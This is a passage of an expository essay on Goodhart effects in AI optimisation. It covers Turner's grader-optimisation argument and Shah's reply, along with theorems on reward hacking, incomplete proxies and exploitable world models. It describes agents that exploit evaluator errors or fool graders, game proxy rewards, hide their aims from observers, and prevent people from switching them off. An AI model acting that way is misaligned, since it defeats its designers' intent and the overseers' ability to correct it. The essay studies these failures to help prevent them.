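Many policies will usually meet the target, so the agent can also consider safety when choosing among them. It might favour actions that keep outcomes predictable, resemble a default policy, or avoid states from which a malfunction could cause great disorder. Dima and colleagues advised against maximising these safety measures, because that would bring back the original problem. They proposed that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

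An agent that only has to reach a minimum could still choose the maximum. A target with an upper limit rules that out on average, but dangerous extremes can still average out to an acceptable value. For example, the greenhouse agent could meet a target average of 22 degrees by keeping the temperature at 2 degrees on half the days and 42 degrees on the rest, so the additional safety criteria are essential.

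A target doesn't remove errors either. In the earlier example with normal distributions, plans that score 2 have an average true value of 1. An agent that treats scores as true values will fall short of its target on average, though it has no reason to look for the plans with the largest errors.

A demanding target can also leave few safe options. The method lets designers require that an event happen with at least a given probability. If the owner asks for a 99.9 per cent chance of harvesting 50 kg during a drought, ordinary watering plans may not meet this target, and the agent may have to take the neighbours' water.

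## The view that an agent should not aim at high evaluations

Quantilizers and target ranges limit how far an agent pushes its score. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent shouldn't be trying to find highly rated plans at all, because a plan that fools the evaluator serves that aim as well as a good plan does.

### An actor and a grader

Turner described a common design in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and they train the actor to propose plans that the grader rates highly. If the training works perfectly, the actor aims for high ratings and pursues diamonds only as one way to get them. Turner called this *grader optimisation*, meaning that the actor tries mainly or only to increase the grader's output.

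A commenter who defended Turner's view distinguished wanting a high predicted score, U(ŝ), which is what the grader outputs, from wanting a high score for what really happens, U(s). Suppose the greenhouse agent finds a plan with a predicted leaf area of 120 and knows that the prediction is wrong. An agent that wants real leaves rejects the plan, but one that wants high predicted scores accepts it and might study the world model to find more such errors. Wanting real leaves gives an agent a reason to correct its prediction errors, though the agent would still exploit the difference between leaves and edible crop.

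Turner's argument concerns what a trained agent is trying to do. The failure it describes is narrower than the one in Doom, where the controllers didn't need any information about the score.

He distinguished this problem from physical tampering with the grader. A grader can be a purely mathematical function, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the actor can't tamper with him, but it can look for a plan that would have misled him. Judging futures by the present utility function doesn't solve the problem either, because the actor can look for errors in that function too.

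If trainers give an agent a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond during training, the reward changes how the agent makes later decisions. Turner held that the agent may come to want diamonds, or something else, without ever wanting reward.

He thought his argument ruled out several proposals, including approval-directed agents with many possible actions. If an action can be a three-paragraph message, some messages will probably manipulate the person whose approval counts. He expected the problem to be mild if the agent has only a few simple actions to choose from. His personal estimate was about a 95 per cent chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent if the grader is somewhat smarter.

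### Two children

Turner illustrated the argument with a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She can change his motives in one of two ways. *Evaluation-child* wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well. *Value-child* wants to work hard and behave well.

At first, both children improve. Evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them, and hard work gets good ratings. As he learns more about her, he notices that she is attracted to the gym teacher and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans involving the teacher. He starts spending less time on his work and more time near the gym.

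If evaluation-child becomes extremely intelligent, he may find much larger errors in his model of his mother. Perhaps the model rates most plans an 8 or a 9, but rates a plan in which he draws strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head by 63 degrees at 10 million. He would choose that plan even if his real mother never saw the blackboard, because he is maximising the model's rating.

Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan. He discards any plan that he predicts would involve neglecting his work. As he becomes more intelligent, he also tries to keep his values from changing, since he expects to work less hard if they do.

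The mother therefore gets what she wanted only from value-child, even though she gave evaluation-child exactly the motive she chose. Turner compared designs like evaluation-child to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside it. The designers put resources into both a part of the system that tries to fool the grader and a part that tries to keep the grader from being fooled.

Turner also noticed that simple goals don't seem to make grading much easier. A sufficiently intelligent actor with many real-world plans to choose from could fool a grader even if the goal were only to pet a dog, move a strawberry or play noughts and crosses. He took this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values.

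### Turner's objection to the word "Goodhart"

Turner accepted that "Goodhart" might describe the failure accurately, but thought the label hid the mechanism. He gave the example of two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. If either became superintelligent, he would expect them to make diamonds despite their different goals, but he would not expect this of a superintelligent AI that cares about evaluations of diamonds.

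Both comparisons involve two goals that don't quite match. Turner thought it was better to explain the different results by following each agent's reasoning step by step. The person who prefers white diamonds looks for ways to make diamonds, while the AI looks for ways to get a high evaluation, which include exploiting any mistake in the evaluator. Someone who thinks only in terms of proxies might instead say that pink and white diamonds are closer to each other than diamonds are to evaluations of diamonds, but Turner thought this explanation left out too much.

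The earlier results on heavy-tailed errors support part of this view, since we can infer little from a small average error about what a search will find. But those results don't depend on what an agent wants. Selection favours errors even if the agent is sincerely looking for diamonds.

### Planning without maximising over all plans

One reply to Turner is that any intelligent agent must maximise some evaluation over all possible plans. Considering one more plan seems harmless, because the agent can always reject it. Turner agreed that considering more plans is harmless when the plans are ordinary. But in a large enough space, the evaluation procedure will rate some plans too highly, and an agent that considers every plan has to rate them all correctly.

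He described how value-child might plan on his first day back at school. When his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, value-child predicts from his world model that the conversation will leave him still thinking about the game in his maths class. He looks for a way out of it, so he asks another boy about a homework problem and walks away. He considers only a few possibilities and uses his values to decide which to develop further. His prediction of how hard he will work affects the choice, but he isn't looking for the plan that maximises that prediction.

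Considering fewer plans also reduces the ordinary effects of selection. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, an agent that picks the best-scoring of three plans overrates it by 0.60 on average, compared with 2.72 for the best of 10,000. But the chosen plan's average true value falls by as much as the overestimate does.

Turner doubted the milder alternatives. If an agent picks at random from all plans above a high threshold, most of those plans might involve building a dangerous AI, since there may be more ways to do this than to complete the task directly. He asked what trusted distribution a quantilizer should use and how to choose its cut-off. He also thought that banning suspicious plans amounted to specifying the utility function correctly for every plan.

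Someone objected that Turner's argument was too broad, because a grader could give 1 to a single harmless plan, such as sitting on a chair and chewing gum in an exact way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed that maximising this score would be safe. He limited his claim to cases where people want an agent to find a good plan that they could not have specified themselves.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that an agent which searches a large space for high ratings may exploit errors in them, but he disagreed that this is a reason to prefer an agent like value-child. He argued that a useful AI's plans have to be very strongly selected, however it works internally. Some process uses information from people about what is good to shape those plans, and if that process goes slightly wrong, the plans will be strongly selected for the wrong thing.

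Turner's story assumes that the mother gave value-child the right values. Shah asked why she wouldn't instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work. This child might take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse marks. He isn't trying to fool anyone, but his mother still doesn't get what she wanted.

Similar errors can occur when trainers reward an AI for making diamonds. If the AI shows them a picture of a diamond and they mistake it for a real one, they may reinforce a desire to produce pictures of diamonds. If they reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", the AI may later fill the universe with clear quartz. These errors arise during training, whereas evaluation-child's errors arise when he plans, but both come from misjudging what a plan achieves.

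To Shah, generating only two or three plans didn't seem inherently safer, because those plans can't be random if the agent is to achieve anything difficult. Suppose the three plans value-child considers were already selected as the highest-scoring of 10,000, using the same estimates he uses to compare the three. He then picks the best-scoring of all 10,000 and overrates it by 2.72, as before. Turner's proposal therefore helps only if the process that generates the plans does not itself favour plans the agent overrates.

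The commenter who defended Turner replied that grader optimisation gives designers an extra problem to solve. Whether they want the agent to hold certain values directly or to seek high ratings, they have to instil that motive. If they choose high ratings, they also need a grader that the agent can't exploit.

Shah answered that both requirements stem from the difficulty of judging an AI's plans correctly. To instil the right values, trainers must recognise which plans really make diamonds. If they can do that, they already have a robust grader. He admitted that this argument was loose, because instilling good values might require an 80 per cent solution to the problem, while a safe grader required one of more than 99 per cent.

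Much of the disagreement depends on that difference. Turner thought that values could be imperfect without causing disaster, whereas one greatly overrated plan could be enough to ruin grader optimisation. His example was a value that controls a person's decisions only when that person sees a particular QR code, which would probably make little difference to the person's life. Shah agreed that losing one piece of a value need not destroy it, but he worried about values that point at the wrong thing, such as pictures of diamonds, because the agent would use all its intelligence to pursue them.

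A grader also has to withstand every plan the agent invents after training, while the trainers' judgements only have to be good enough during training. Shah doubted that this was such an advantage. An agent that keeps getting smarter could damage its own values, much as people might if they could edit their brains. It would need to be cautious, and he thought a good grader could be just as cautious by rejecting plans that would make the agent too clever for the grader. Such a grader could also examine the reasoning behind a plan, or even the agent's whole training history, as well as the finished plan.

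Shah saw one advantage in grader optimisation. People often don't know what they want, and a grader can favour plans that help them find out. An agent that already values diamonds is less useful to people who haven't decided between diamonds and sapphires. At the end of the exchange, the commenter still thought direct values were more promising, though not obviously so, and Shah still thought the comparison was unclear.

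### An agent that values diamonds still estimates them

Other commenters questioned whether Turner had removed the grader. An agent that values diamonds must have some internal way of recognising them, and its concept of a diamond may differ from its programmer's. One commenter pointed out that the programmer would then see the agent as exploiting an error, while the agent would think it had found an excellent way to make diamonds. The conflict remains, but it is easy to overlook if the description leaves out the programmer.

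Another commenter compared the internal evaluation to a person's feeling that something is a good idea. It is almost a truism that people do what they feel motivated to do, but only a certain kind of hedonist is trying to produce that feeling. Turner said he didn't disagree with this distinction, and that he objected to agents whose main aim is to make their internal evaluation high, not to agents that merely have one.

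Shah thought that even an agent with direct values might have to defend its concepts against its own search. Suppose it finds a way to make diamonds more efficiently by allowing a few impurities. Even a gain of 0.001 per cent would be valuable to an agent with many factories, so it has a reason to keep testing how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Turner's defender replied that the agent would want to avoid a mistake, and might look for improvements that don't raise the question. Shah responded that an agent which wants high evaluations could be just as careful about preserving what it wants.

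Turner conceded that value-child's model could still lead him to greatly overrate a bad plan. In a commenter's example, which Turner accepted as possible, value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and dies when a friend operates at his request. Turner also thought that one motive can lead someone to misjudge what serves another. For example, someone who wants a gold laptop might persuade himself that buying it helps others by stimulating the economy. Turner maintained only that value-child is not looking for such mistakes and would try to avoid them.

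This concession does not solve model exploitation, since a greenhouse agent that sincerely wants a healthy crop will still overheat the plants if its model wrongly predicts that heat helps. Turner's proposal removes a motive for finding such plans and may give the agent a motive to check for them, but the agent can't check for errors it has no reason to suspect.

### What the two sides would expect to see

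Turner's distinction implies some differences in behaviour. Evaluation-child would want to know the plan with the highest possible rating, whatever it was. A person who compares many plans to make a good decision might be curious about that plan but would have no strong desire to carry it out. As evaluation-child grew more capable, he would study his evaluator to exploit it, while value-child would try to protect his own judgement from errors.

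Shah would expect grader optimisers and agents with direct values to produce similar results in the world if their designers made comparable mistakes. He challenged his opponents to describe a failure of grader optimisation that has no equally likely counterpart in an agent with direct values. An agent that wants high evaluations might, for example, alter its own brain so that it believes it has diamonds, but an agent that was supposed to value diamonds might have learned to value the sight of them and alter its brain in the same way.

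Turner's defender gave the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, a successful agent may have learned to aim for the coin or just to go right. Moving the coin shows which one it learned. Researchers could run a similar test by planting an error in a grader and letting a trained agent discover it. An agent that aims for high ratings and one that aims for diamonds might behave identically before the discovery, but afterwards the first should use the error and the second should ignore it.

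An agent that ignored the error would show that the kind of mind Turner describes is possible, which Shah doesn't deny. To settle their disagreement, researchers would have to use flawed judgements to train agents and measure how often the agents acquire the intended values. They would then compare that rate with how often agents that directly optimise equally flawed judgements exploit them.

Observing behaviour may not be enough if an agent has a reason to hide its aims. Shah and Turner's defender agreed that researchers might do better to examine why an agent chose a plan, using methods that reveal its internal reasoning. Turner later reread his essay and called it a medium-sized insight into how agents, sometimes including people, think. He thought it might eventually apply to agents built from language models.

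### What a recoverable world model shows

In a result that bears on part of this dispute, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must contain an accurate model of its environment. This holds even if the agent wasn't designed with one. Anyone who can give the agent goals and see which actions it chooses can work out the model from its policy.

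The method makes the agent choose between two goals. Suppose opening a vent in a hot greenhouse has a 30 per cent chance of cooling it by the next step. The agent has to return to the hot greenhouse 20 times and open the vent each time. It succeeds if it first switches on a lamp and the greenhouse then cools on at most r of those tries, or if it first rings a bell and the greenhouse then cools on more than r of them. Its first action shows which outcome it considers more likely.

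The chance of cooling at most 5 times is 42 per cent, and at most 6 times, 61 per cent. An optimal agent therefore rings the bell when r is 5 and switches on the lamp when r is 6. Dividing 6 by 20 recovers the probability of 0.3. Repeating the procedure for other states and actions gives a model of the whole environment.

A real agent makes mistakes, so the theorem includes a failure rate δ. For every goal of up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

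|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 parts and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 parts. Even with δ at 0.9, the error for the longer goals is at most about 0.02. By contrast, nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must achieve in the next step, because it needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

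The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always knows where it is. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because they failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models' error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater length n.

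If value-child and evaluation-child can both achieve enough long goals, both must contain a world model. An agent with direct values therefore still risks making prediction errors. The model can also be inaccurate about rare events. With goals of 101 parts and δ = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of 0.0047 for an event whose true probability is 0.001. The agent could think the event is impossible, or more than five times as likely as it is.

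Richens and colleagues stated explicitly that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without comparing any plans. They also pointed out that a utility function and a world model can be fitted even to an agent that acts at random, so describing behaviour as maximisation doesn't reveal the process behind it.

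The definition of a general agent gives Shah's view some support. If δ is small, the agent succeeds almost as often as the best possible policy would, so it must select its actions well, by whatever method. But success here means reaching the real states named in the goal. The theorem assumes that the agent does what it was asked, and leaves open how to train one that aims at diamonds instead of high ratings.

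*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the environment. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. An agent that can't see the whole state can achieve a goal without knowing it, since the goal refers to real states that the agent may be unable to observe.

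Cifuentes noted that an agent whose goals refer only to observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, for example if every state looks the same. A greenhouse agent that is good only at producing camera readings may therefore know little about leaves. But an agent that knows all about leaves may still care only about the readings, so its knowledge does not show that its goals are about leaves.

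## Whether a better model or proxy can rule the failure out

An agent can fail because its world model is inaccurate or because its proxy rewards the wrong thing, so improving only one of them isn't enough. Improving both should be enough if small errors can do only a little harm. If even a tiny error could allow a disaster, designers also have to limit what the agent does with its scores.

### A proxy that leaves something out

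*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses proxies that omit some of the things people value. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility increases with each of them. The proxy utility increases with J of the attributes and ignores the rest. Every attribute uses limited resources and has a minimum value. A robot changes the world gradually and may take any feasible route along which the proxy utility eventually approaches its highest possible value.

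Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being.

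| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy utility | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades are good. Lowering well-being from 7 to 6 frees enough resources to raise revenue from 1 to 3.7. Trading away the last unit of well-being raises revenue by only 0.07, but the system still does it because well-being doesn't count towards its score.

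Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, but the harm has no limit under one condition. For any level of utility u, consider the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u, ignoring the attributes' minimums. The condition is that this set is *compact* for every u, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Then, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every route the robot might take, the robot will eventually push utility down to u or lower, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness,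 some incomplete proxy and route avoid the harm however low the minimums are.

Compactness is likely when people care less about each extra unit of an attribute, or when each extra unit takes more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combined these effects in an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained from slightly more of it divided by the resources this uses. At the start of the example, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and well-being has a sensitivity of 0.07. Midway, all four attributes have a sensitivity of 0.1, so no further trade can increase utility.

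A better proxy reduces the harm in this example. If the designers also measure diversity, the system ends with 5.8 for each measured attribute and a true utility of 17.3, which is higher than at the start. Well-being still falls to 0. If it could fall much further, and each fall freed more resources, leaving only well-being out of the proxy would be enough to cause unlimited harm.

### Fixing or updating the proxy

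One proposed remedy is to make the robot leave the attributes omitted from the proxy unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, but this restriction can rule out useful trades. In the example, the system uses all its resources from the start, so it can't improve revenue or engagement without lowering diversity or well-being. Under this remedy, true utility would therefore stay at 16.

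People could also keep updating the proxy so that it always covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Revenue and engagement are the right choice until midway, when people should switch the robot off. Updating the proxy works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot could destroy much of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe way to prevent that is to switch it off immediately.

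Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state. At each step, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. For instance, it could trade well-being for revenue until both reach 5, then do the same with diversity and engagement.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that designers who could follow this procedure wouldn't need a proxy. To know each attribute's sensitivity, they would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. Leaving an attribute unchanged is also difficult if nobody can measure it.

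Neth suggests a less ambitious procedure in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and try to build a better one. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell because the harm may appear late or unrelated events may hide it. An AI system may also prevent people from switching it off.

### A dispute about the conditions for harm

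Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where true utility is x + y and the proxy counts only happiness. Neither attribute can be negative, and resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Maximising the proxy removes all beauty and raises happiness to 4.25. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether maximising the proxy is harmful. The unlimited harm in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires a low enough minimum, and beauty can't fall below 0 here.

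The condition also excludes cases where maximising a proxy is clearly harmful. Suppose the utility function uses an S-shaped curve to convert x + y into a number between 0 and 1. The best and worst states stay the same, and an agent that starts with 3 of each still makes the world worse. But compactness now fails, as it does for any utility function with a lower bound. If u is low enough, every state has a utility of at least u, and the set of states that the resources allow is unbounded once the minimums are ignored.

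Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the present.

A robot that fully maximises the proxy misses the best outcome under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance it leaves things worse than they were at the start. The example satisfies Actual Balance if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, but not if it starts with 2 of each.

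These conditions fit the examples better than compactness does, though Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that the omitted attributes end up at their minimums, and Actual Balance adds the assumption that this outcome is worse than the present. It is useful because it gives designers a definite question. For example, a greenhouse owner who measures only crop weight can ask whether any harvest would make up for tomatoes with no taste.

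When each attribute starts at 3, fully optimising the proxy leaves true utility 1.75 below its starting value and 2.40 below its maximum possible value. Discovering and maximising the true utility function would therefore be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than 2.40. These losses are for full optimisation. Neither Neth's conditions nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems give the rate at which harm appears, so an agent that stops early might do only good.

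### Rewards that disagree about two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could never make the true outcome worse, whatever route the optimiser takes. They called two reward functions *hackable* if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the proxy and the true reward function. The two functions are *unhackable* if no change from one policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ while lowering J₂.

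Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. The proxy then never scores an option above one that the owner values more.

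That changes if the robot can randomise its actions. It might clean only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Or it might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic 90 per cent of the time, for an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem shows that this happens very generally. Suppose the available policies include some policy and all small variations on it. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

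A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two reward functions weight these frequencies in genuinely different ways, some small change to a policy will raise one total and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because they still include small variations in every direction. Neither does considering only nearly deterministic policies.

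With a finite list of policies, however, any reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually changed the reward function towards its opposite and stopped when two policies first tied. The new function gives those policies equal value but doesn't reverse any preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later fixed a small gap in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line.

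Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, so designers can't safely optimise them. They recommended using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. This advice is sensible, but the theorem does not prove that optimising a hackable reward function will do harm. In the example, a robot that maximises the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, which earns at least 2 of the 3 available points, even though the proxy ranks some other policies in the wrong order.

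They acknowledged that their definition was arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition treats the true and proxy rewards alike, so a policy with a high true reward but a low proxy reward can make the pair hackable even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A simple policy of this kind is more worrying because the agent might find it early in training, which could lead its designers to trust the proxy. The true reward could then fall as training continued.

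*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less demanding definition. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the cleaning robot's base policy is to toss a coin for each room, its average true reward is 1.5. Maximising the proxy raises the true reward to at least 2, so this isn't reward hacking under the newer definition.

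A better proxy may be able to rule out this kind of failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for its repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. This guarantee can hold even if the proxy ranks some policies incorrectly.

### World models that reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same idea to world models. It calls two models *exploitable* for a given task if one ranks policy π strictly above policy π′ and the other ranks π′ strictly above π. If one of the models describes the real world, the other ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

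This definition concerns how a model ranks policies, not the size of its errors. Suppose two watering policies would produce 4.0 and 3.8 kg of tomatoes. A model that predicts 8.0 and 7.6 kg is very inaccurate but ranks them correctly. A model that predicts 3.9 and 4.0 kg is much more accurate but reverses the ranking, so an owner who acted on it would choose the second policy and harvest 0.2 kg less.

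The theorem about rewards doesn't automatically apply to world models, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the world model's probabilities, since each prediction affects all later steps. For example, suppose a plant earns a reward of 1 on each day it is alive, its chance of surviving to the next day is p, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is about 3.6 when p is 0.8 and 10 when p is 1. When p is 0.9, halfway between, the value is about 5.3. If the value were linear in p, it would be about 6.8, the average of 3.6 and 10.

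Probabilities also have to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a world model, unlike a reward function, has no exact opposite. Skalse and colleagues used the opposite of a reward function in their proof about finite lists.

The 2026 paper avoids these problems by looking at how value changes with the *policy*. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so the value varies smoothly with those probabilities. We can therefore ask which small changes to any given policy would raise its value under each model.

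If a small change to a policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. To avoid this, the two values must rise and fall together under every small change. The paper proves that if they do so throughout even a small region of policies, the two models rank all policies in the same order.

Any set that contains such a region therefore has a reversed pair, unless the models rank all its policies in the same order or one model gives them all the same value. The theorem also covers differences between reward functions, so Skalse and colleagues' result is a special case. As with rewards, a reversed pair exists even among nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

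The parallel breaks down for finite lists of policies. A reward function always has a different but unhackable partner under Skalse and colleagues' corrected conditions, but there is no corresponding guarantee for world models. The paper's counterexample has two states, which we can think of as dry and wet days in the greenhouse. The agent earns 1 for watering on a dry day or not watering on a wet day, and 0 otherwise. It can choose from three policies:

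- water only on dry days, which always earns 1
- water every day, which earns 1 only on dry days
- water only on wet days, which always earns 0

Every world model ranks these policies in that order, whatever it predicts about the weather, so the kind of pair the guarantee promises doesn't exist. But no model can mislead the agent either, which makes the missing guarantee less alarming. The paper leaves open when different but unexploitable models exist for finite lists.

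### The safe horizon

Designers may not mind if a model reverses the ranking of two almost equally good policies. The paper therefore calls two models *ε-exploitable* only if, for some pair of policies, each model prefers a different one by more than ε. It then works out how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal becomes possible.

Let δ be the model's error, measured as the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state, for any state and action. If δ is 0.01, the model never misplaces more than 1 per cent of the probability. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. An earlier theorem shows that the model's estimate of a policy's value can be wrong by at most

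B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

To reverse two policies by more than ε in both directions, the model's errors about them have to add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if B is no greater than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the *safe horizon*:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With ε at 1 and δ at 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 gives (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps.

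| Model error δ | Safe horizon if ε = 1 | Safe horizon if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 32.2 |

Making the model 100 times as accurate therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long. Over the longer horizon, the same tolerance is also stricter relative to the largest possible total. A reversal of 1 is about 9 per cent of that total over 11 steps, and about 1 per cent over 101 steps. If designers instead tolerate a reversal of up to a tenth of the largest possible total, the formula for B gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps with an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 with an error of 0.0001.

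The paper proves by example that the limit can't be improved without further assumptions. The same example can be set in a greenhouse with two water valves, where the crop earns 1 per day while it is alive. One valve is safe, and the other has a 1 per cent chance each day of causing a flood that kills the crop for good. The world model is correct except that it has the two valves swapped, so δ is 0.01 and the planner chooses the dangerous valve.

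| Effective horizon | Value of the safe valve | Value of the dangerous valve | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

The same small error makes a short-sighted agent lose 9 per cent of the possible reward and a far-sighted agent lose half of it. The far-sighted agent has much more to lose from a flood.

Such cases are the worst possible, and the paper's other examples are milder. A computer search found two exploitable pairs of models in an environment with three states, where the largest possible total was 10. The worst reversal was 0.66 for the first pair and 4.35 for the second, below the theorem's limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

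The formula is hard to use in practice, mainly because δ depends on the model's worst prediction in any state. The greenhouse model may be accurate between 15 and 30 degrees but completely wrong at 45. Then δ is 1, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only two steps. Designers also can't calculate δ without knowing the real probabilities. The formula is more useful if something keeps the agent in familiar states, as pessimistic planning tries to do, because δ then only has to cover those states.

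### From a reversed pair to a bad choice

A planner uses a world model to choose one policy, so a mistake about two policies it would never choose does no harm. When a mistake does affect the choice, the bound B still limits the loss. The model can underrate the best policy by at most B and overrate another by at most B, so the chosen policy is at most 2B worse than the best one. With an error of 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 11. If the horizon stays fixed, this limit shrinks towards zero as the model improves.

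A similar limit applies to proxy rewards. If the proxy is off by at most η per step over an effective horizon of h steps, its estimate of a policy's total value is off by at most ηh. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore falls short of the best policy's true value by at most 2ηh. In the greenhouse, an error of at most 0.01 per day over an effective horizon of 11 days would mean a shortfall of at most 0.22.

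Any imperfect model or proxy can therefore still rank two policies in the wrong order, even as the harm this could do becomes negligible. The theorem about nearly optimal policies is compatible with this. If every policy in the set is within 0.01 of the best in true value, choosing the worse of two loses at most 0.01 of true value. But if the policies are nearly optimal only according to the proxy, their true values may be very different.

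Engineers can therefore make the failure harmless by making the *largest* error small, not just the average one. Bounding the largest error, like proving safety, is more realistic for a chemical plant than for an agent that acts throughout society.

### An argument for limiting optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI systems. It argues that training never fully achieves its stated objective because the network can't represent every possible function, its training data are only a sample of what it will encounter, and the optimisation algorithm stops short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers intend, so some gap between their intentions and the system's behaviour is unavoidable.

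The argument is convincing so far. To show that stronger optimisation makes the gap harmful, the paper relies on results from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi. It acknowledges that these results cover only specific families of error distributions and that developers can't know in advance which case applies. It still calls the harmful case a "plausible default", because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained and the gap can grow in any of them.

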